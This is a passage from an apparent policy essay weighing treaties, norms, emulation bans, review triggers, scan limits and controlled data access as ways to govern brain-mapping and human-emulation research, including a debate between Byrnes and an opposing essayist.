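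Inspectors might well catch more than half of attempts at a quick human scan. For maps and models of mouse brains, the chance of detection (q in the two-country example) is probably close to zero, so larger penalties would make little difference.

### The dispute over norms and treaties

If inspectors can't see most of the research, an agreement would have to rely on scientists' own sense of what is acceptable. Byrnes and the essayist who opposes emulation research argued about this in 2026. They were discussing dangerous AI research in general, but much of what they said applies to neuroscience.

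The essayist accepts that nobody can stop people from thinking about how intelligence works, but hopes that treaties, norms, stigma and public opinion together could make them afraid to share their ideas and feel guilty for having pursued them. This pressure would not last forever or prevent every leak, but it might delay dangerous work considerably.

Byrnes agrees that this could happen in principle but finds it extraordinarily unlikely. He thinks governments would have to shut down basic research related to AI everywhere on Earth to stop AGI permanently. He points out that basic research that might lead to cheap new ways of enriching uranium, or to terrible plagues that someone could make in a garage, is still legal, and that it has never been anyone's job to check for such dangers. He adds that the United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm and failed, first in practice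 and then in court.

His examples are somewhat too strong. In 2001 the American government classified parts of a private Australian company's laser enrichment process. The July 2026 policy on pathogens also requires federally funded institutions to check their own work. The court case he mentions was probably the one over encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the controls violated free speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. Still, these exceptions concern bombs and pandemics, and they took decades to come about. An American law against publishing segmentation software or a model of a neuron would face the same free speech objection, with a much less obvious danger to justify it.

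Byrnes also doubts that people will act early. In his account, people have warned about AI since Alan Turing, but almost nobody cared until superintelligence seemed close. Those who are now concerned mostly want to restrict the particular kind of AI they see coming. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to restrict neuroscience now, since most neuroscientists expect human emulation to take the rest of the century or longer.

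He also warns that norms against dangerous research can easily end up supporting it. Many researchers developing new kinds of AI already describe their work as a contribution to safety, and he thinks most of them believe it. He compares them to environmentalists who oppose nuclear power and so harm the environment they want to protect. The essayist replies that a pause would need extreme scepticism about such claims, and concedes that this would not be easy. It would be even harder in neuroscience, because a researcher who says a brain map will help people with Alzheimer's disease may well be right.

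Earlier restrictions partly support both Byrnes's pessimism and the essayist's hope. Stigma and law seem to have held back heritable genome editing, but most scientists already condemned it. Brain mapping, by contrast, wins prizes and appears on magazine covers, so Byrnes's pessimism seems well founded for precursor research. The essayist's hope is more reasonable for experiments that many people would find disturbing, such as running an unfinished copy of a human mind.

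### Smaller agreements

**A ban on running human emulations** would need the least scientific agreement, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of whether emulation is feasible or what is holding it back. People who think emulations could make AI safer, such as Salamon, would object to a permanent ban but might accept one that ended once governments had decided what legal status emulations should have and how to test them.

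Defining what to ban is difficult. The Fudan group has already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, and few people would want to make that a crime. A law could instead cover any model built from synapse-level scans of most of a human brain, including one averaged from many donors, as Emma was. It would not cover a system trained to imitate a person without a scan. It would also allow every earlier stage, including emulations of mice that might suffer, research that produces ideas AI companies could borrow, and the accumulation of human scans. Once those scans existed, any company with a large enough computing cluster could break the ban in an afternoon.

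**A review triggered by a mouse emulation** would postpone the debate over restrictions until there was better evidence. 80,000 Hours expects emulations of simple animals to give society some warning, and an agreement to hold the review would require signatories to consider restrictions when that warning came. People who disagree about when emulation will arrive could all sign it, since those who think emulation is centuries away would expect the review never to happen.

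They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a mouse emulation. Otherwise people would dispute every announcement, as they could dispute Eon's fly. They could start from the project that came second in the workshop's vote, whose members wanted to upload the simplest possible set of neurons, verify that the copy had kept a memory, and develop measures of success for larger systems. Researchers could train one mouse to run a maze, leave another untrained, map both brains, and test whether outsiders could tell from the emulations which mouse knew the route.

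A developer could avoid the trigger by skipping the test or keeping the result secret. The agreement would also need a default, such as a halt to whole-brain human scans until the review ended. Otherwise the discussion would begin just as investors became most interested in the answer. Metzinger would consider this arrangement too late, because the mouse that triggered the review might already be suffering.

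**Limits on human or primate scans** need wider agreement, because neuroscientists would have to accept that tissue samples and smaller animals can answer most medical questions. Many might agree to forgo a complete human brain map, which nobody can afford yet, but they would be less willing to give up primate maps. Japan has invested in marmoset research because mice are a poor guide to some human disorders. A marmoset scan would also be far easier to hide than a human one, because a marmoset's brain is only about 15 times the size of a mouse's.

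This limit would divide people who worry about AI. The essayist would probably welcome it, while Byrnes hopes for a human connectome around 2040 to help make AI safe. The limit would not stop recording, modelling, or mouse research that makes a later human scan cheaper.

**Controlled access to data** would let mapping continue but require researchers to apply to use the most detailed maps. Scientists would have to agree that the risk of misuse outweighs the benefits of open data, and many in connectomics would resist, because free access to maps is a large part of the field's success. Some people close to emulation are more sympathetic. At the workshop, Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI safety, stressed the confidentiality of technical insights and wanted better ways to share them cautiously. The OECD recommendation promotes open science but also allows for access agreements.

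Human genetics shows that controlled access can work. NIH has for years required researchers to apply for much of its genetic data, and most put up with it. But the purpose of the controls can change, as it did in 2025 when NIH cut off institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases. If NIH did the same with brain maps, China would have a good reason to make its own and no reason to join a wider agreement. Controlled access also would not restrict the maps of fly brains and mouse cortex that people have already downloaded, or data that a company collects itself.
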